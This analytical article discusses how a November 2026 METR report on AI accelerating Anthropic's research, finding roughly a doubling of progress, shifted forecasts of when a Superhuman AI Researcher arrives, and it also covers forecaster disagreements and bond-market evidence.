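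On 5 November 2026, METR published the evidence that changed the most forecasts that year. Four of its researchers had studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to training compute, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys and records of code changes, and they interviewed key staff about 15 times.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They based this estimate on all the evidence they saw, whereas the 1.9-fold rise on Anthropic's capability index is a single measurement. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

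The result depended on unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. With these models included, the data no longer fit the argument that Mythos was a one-off step and that the rate of progress had not changed. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR acknowledges that the removal leaves the public relying on its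 judgment far more than is ideal. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work.

METR also said its figure might be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, because Anthropic's research sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, or because the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio even if nothing unusual had happened since. The figure might be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, because Anthropic was still automating more of its research, or because the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves, and their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during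 the study.

METR's companion report suggests that even a well-informed reader of Anthropic's own publications could have had an outdated view of the company's AI progress. In the report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall.

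### Why forecasters had thought a doubling so unlikely

A doubling in the pace of progress requires much more than a doubling in the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.) Better models come from more training compute as well as better software. If software normally supplies a share s of the growth in effective compute, and software progress becomes x times as fast, overall progress becomes

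1 + s(x − 1)

times as fast. With s between a half and two thirds, overall progress doubles only if software progress becomes 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute are equally important, software progress speeds up by only the square root of the increase in labor. Cotra estimates that the company would need 4 to 9 times as much effective labor, a range that reflects uncertainty about the speedup. Faster progress also uses up new ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labor. Her final estimate, which is very uncertain, is that AI was by then multiplying researchers' labor by about 10.

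This is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, though those informal polls are only modest support for her estimate.

The same equations show why the August forecasts had left so little room for METR's result. Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift was 2x, with a gain that doubled every five months, so it would have been about 2.5x by November. Even if AI had helped just as much with all other research, software progress would have been √2.5, or 1.6, times as fast, and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's figures imply that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast:

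1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

On Cotra's assumptions, that would take an increase in labor of roughly four to six times.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's report. They first checked the probability in their August model of a speedup from AI of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. It was under 4% with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

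They then kept the model and its settings but discarded the simulation runs that did not match METR's estimate in November 2026, and looked at when the remaining runs reached a Superhuman AI Researcher. If they had started with 10,000 runs on Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7x in time. The remaining runs tend to have parameter values that make AI's research ability improve quickly, so they also tend to reach the later milestones early. Their median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

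That date moved later once runs also had to show a speedup of about 1.2x in May 2026. Runs that reach 1.7x in November had typically been below 1.2x in May and climbed faster afterwards, so the second condition selects slower-growing runs. The filtered model was compared with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
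| Linear trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in software uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Filtering is a simple form of Bayes' rule, but it treats METR's estimate as exact. METR's range included 1.3x, and a forecaster who believed the August model should have taken that possibility seriously. Raising the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7x from 4% to 50% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of 24. If METR's report has a factor of 15, an invented figure, the probability rises only to 38%.

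The model seems to have been too confident, though the authors' preliminary search for what went wrong reached no firm conclusion. Because it gave the present state of affairs less than a 4% chance, it is a doubtful guide to what happens next, even after filtering. The simpler extrapolations help because they don't depend on the full model, though most rely on the same report or on Anthropic's figures.

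In their overall forecasts, all the authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median moved the furthest, from about 2030. The linear trend explains much of this, because it gives a date in 2027 even if progress never accelerates again. The very long tail of late dates in Lifland's earlier distribution also contributed. That tail came from runs in which AI adds little to research for many years, and evidence that AI was already adding a lot made those runs less likely. Kokotajlo had put much less probability on late dates and had already given a 50% chance of the milestone arriving before 2029, so his forecast moved less.

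### Disagreement about the size of the update

Cotra called METR's report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but thought most of that change should have happened already. He asked whether people had needed three METR staff to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling them. His objection has some merit, but companies have a financial interest in claiming fast progress, so confirmation from a nonprofit that had seen the data had some value even to people who had read the earlier estimates.

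He also worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a realistic possibility. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. His forecast is therefore much closer to the AI Futures Project's than the tone of their posts suggests.

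The stronger disagreement is with people who doubt that benchmarks reflect what is happening to research. Mother Jones reported later in November that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, had found only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to appear at only one company, so slower progress at OpenAI doesn't rule out METR's conclusion about Anthropic. But OpenAI's staff also use AI heavily, and if that hardly affects OpenAI's pace, some of Anthropic's acceleration may have another cause.

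Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Between June and October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures. The evidence for the fastest progress therefore comes from Anthropic, which has published the least detail, and forecasters have to decide how much to trust the people who have seen that evidence.

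### Bond yields around releases

Investors also revise their expectations when new models appear. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, looked for signs of this in US bond yields around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields should have risen if investors had concluded that explosive growth or extinction was closer (see the section on markets).

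Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds fell on average after AI model releases and stayed lower for weeks. The drop was concentrated in bonds with long maturities, where beliefs about the distant future matter most.

In the economists' model, a fall in yields means that investors either expected slower consumption growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the fall. The change in the probability of extreme outcomes could be small. Under the earlier formula for the largest possible effect, if investors lowered the chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years from 10% to 7%, a 30-year yield would fall by up to 0.11 percentage points. If slower growth were the explanation, investors would have to expect growth to be about 0.11 points a year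 lower for the whole 30 years to produce the same fall, assuming θ is 1.

Neither explanation has to mean the AI models were disappointing. Investors may have expected even more before each release. They may also have expected AI to take workers' jobs, in which case those workers would save more and push yields down even as transformative AI came closer. The economic model can't represent this because it treats everyone as a single average consumer.

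Central bank decisions and inflation figures also complicate the study, because they move yields far more than AI does. If long-term yields typically move by 0.2 points over three weeks for unrelated reasons, the average over 15 separate releases would have a standard error of 0.05 points. But companies often release models within days of each other, and if the 15 releases amounted to only eight independent events, the standard error would be 0.07 points. The study is therefore useful evidence that markets did not respond to new models by pricing in explosive growth, but it is weak evidence about whether investors came to expect AGI earlier or later.

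### Overreaction, underreaction and copying

Forecasters who overreact to new models tend to reverse themselves, while those who underreact tend to keep moving in the same direction. Metaculus users added 11 months to their forecast date around the release of GPT-5, then subtracted 31 months over the following year, so the first move now looks like a mistake. Lifland's medians moved earlier in all three of the 2026 revisions, which is more typical of underreaction. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

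The largest revision, Lifland's in November, was not obviously too large. In August he gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. If the probability between those dates was spread evenly, he gave it about an 18% chance by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher can't come before an Automated Coder, so its chance by the end of 2027 was at most about 18%. Raising that chance to 50% takes a Bayes factor of at least about 4.6. That is large for one report whose best evidence is missing, but not unreasonable for the report combined with Anthropic's own data and several months of fast progress.

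Forecasters seem to have reacted too much to GPT-5 and too little to the evidence of early 2026. METR's figure may still prove too high, and forecasters would then need to reverse some of the November revisions.

It is harder to tell how much forecasters copied one another. Metaculus users barely changed their forecasts between October and February, then changed them sharply after the AI Futures Project published earlier dates. They might have copied the project, or both might have responded to the same models at different speeds. Daily forecasts would help distinguish these explanations, because copying should produce a jump just after a prominent post rather than just after a release or a new measurement.

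The November forecasts were not independent. Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments, and the AI Futures Project's post includes a simple model by Davidson that implies a similar date. All of them relied on METR. Several forecasts of 2027 in the same week are therefore not much stronger evidence than one.

### Why later evidence often matters more than the release

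On release day, forecasters mostly have the benchmarks the developer chose and a few hours of experience with the model. The evidence that moved their dates most in 2026 usually arrived later. Claude Code's revenue took nine months to become impressive, and Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models took more than a year to appear. In the first quarter of 2026, METR's new task set changed Kokotajlo's date more than any single new model did.

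In November the order was reversed, because the models that mattered were not available to the public. A forecaster who updated only on releases would have missed them, then counted their abilities as new when Anthropic eventually released them. Forecasters now need a separate estimate of the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one.

McCandlish said in early November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. Forecasters who already accept METR's estimate should expect the analysis to show that the pace has roughly doubled, so that result should hardly change their dates. A figure near 1.3 times should move their dates later, even though it would still mean that the company was improving its models faster than before.
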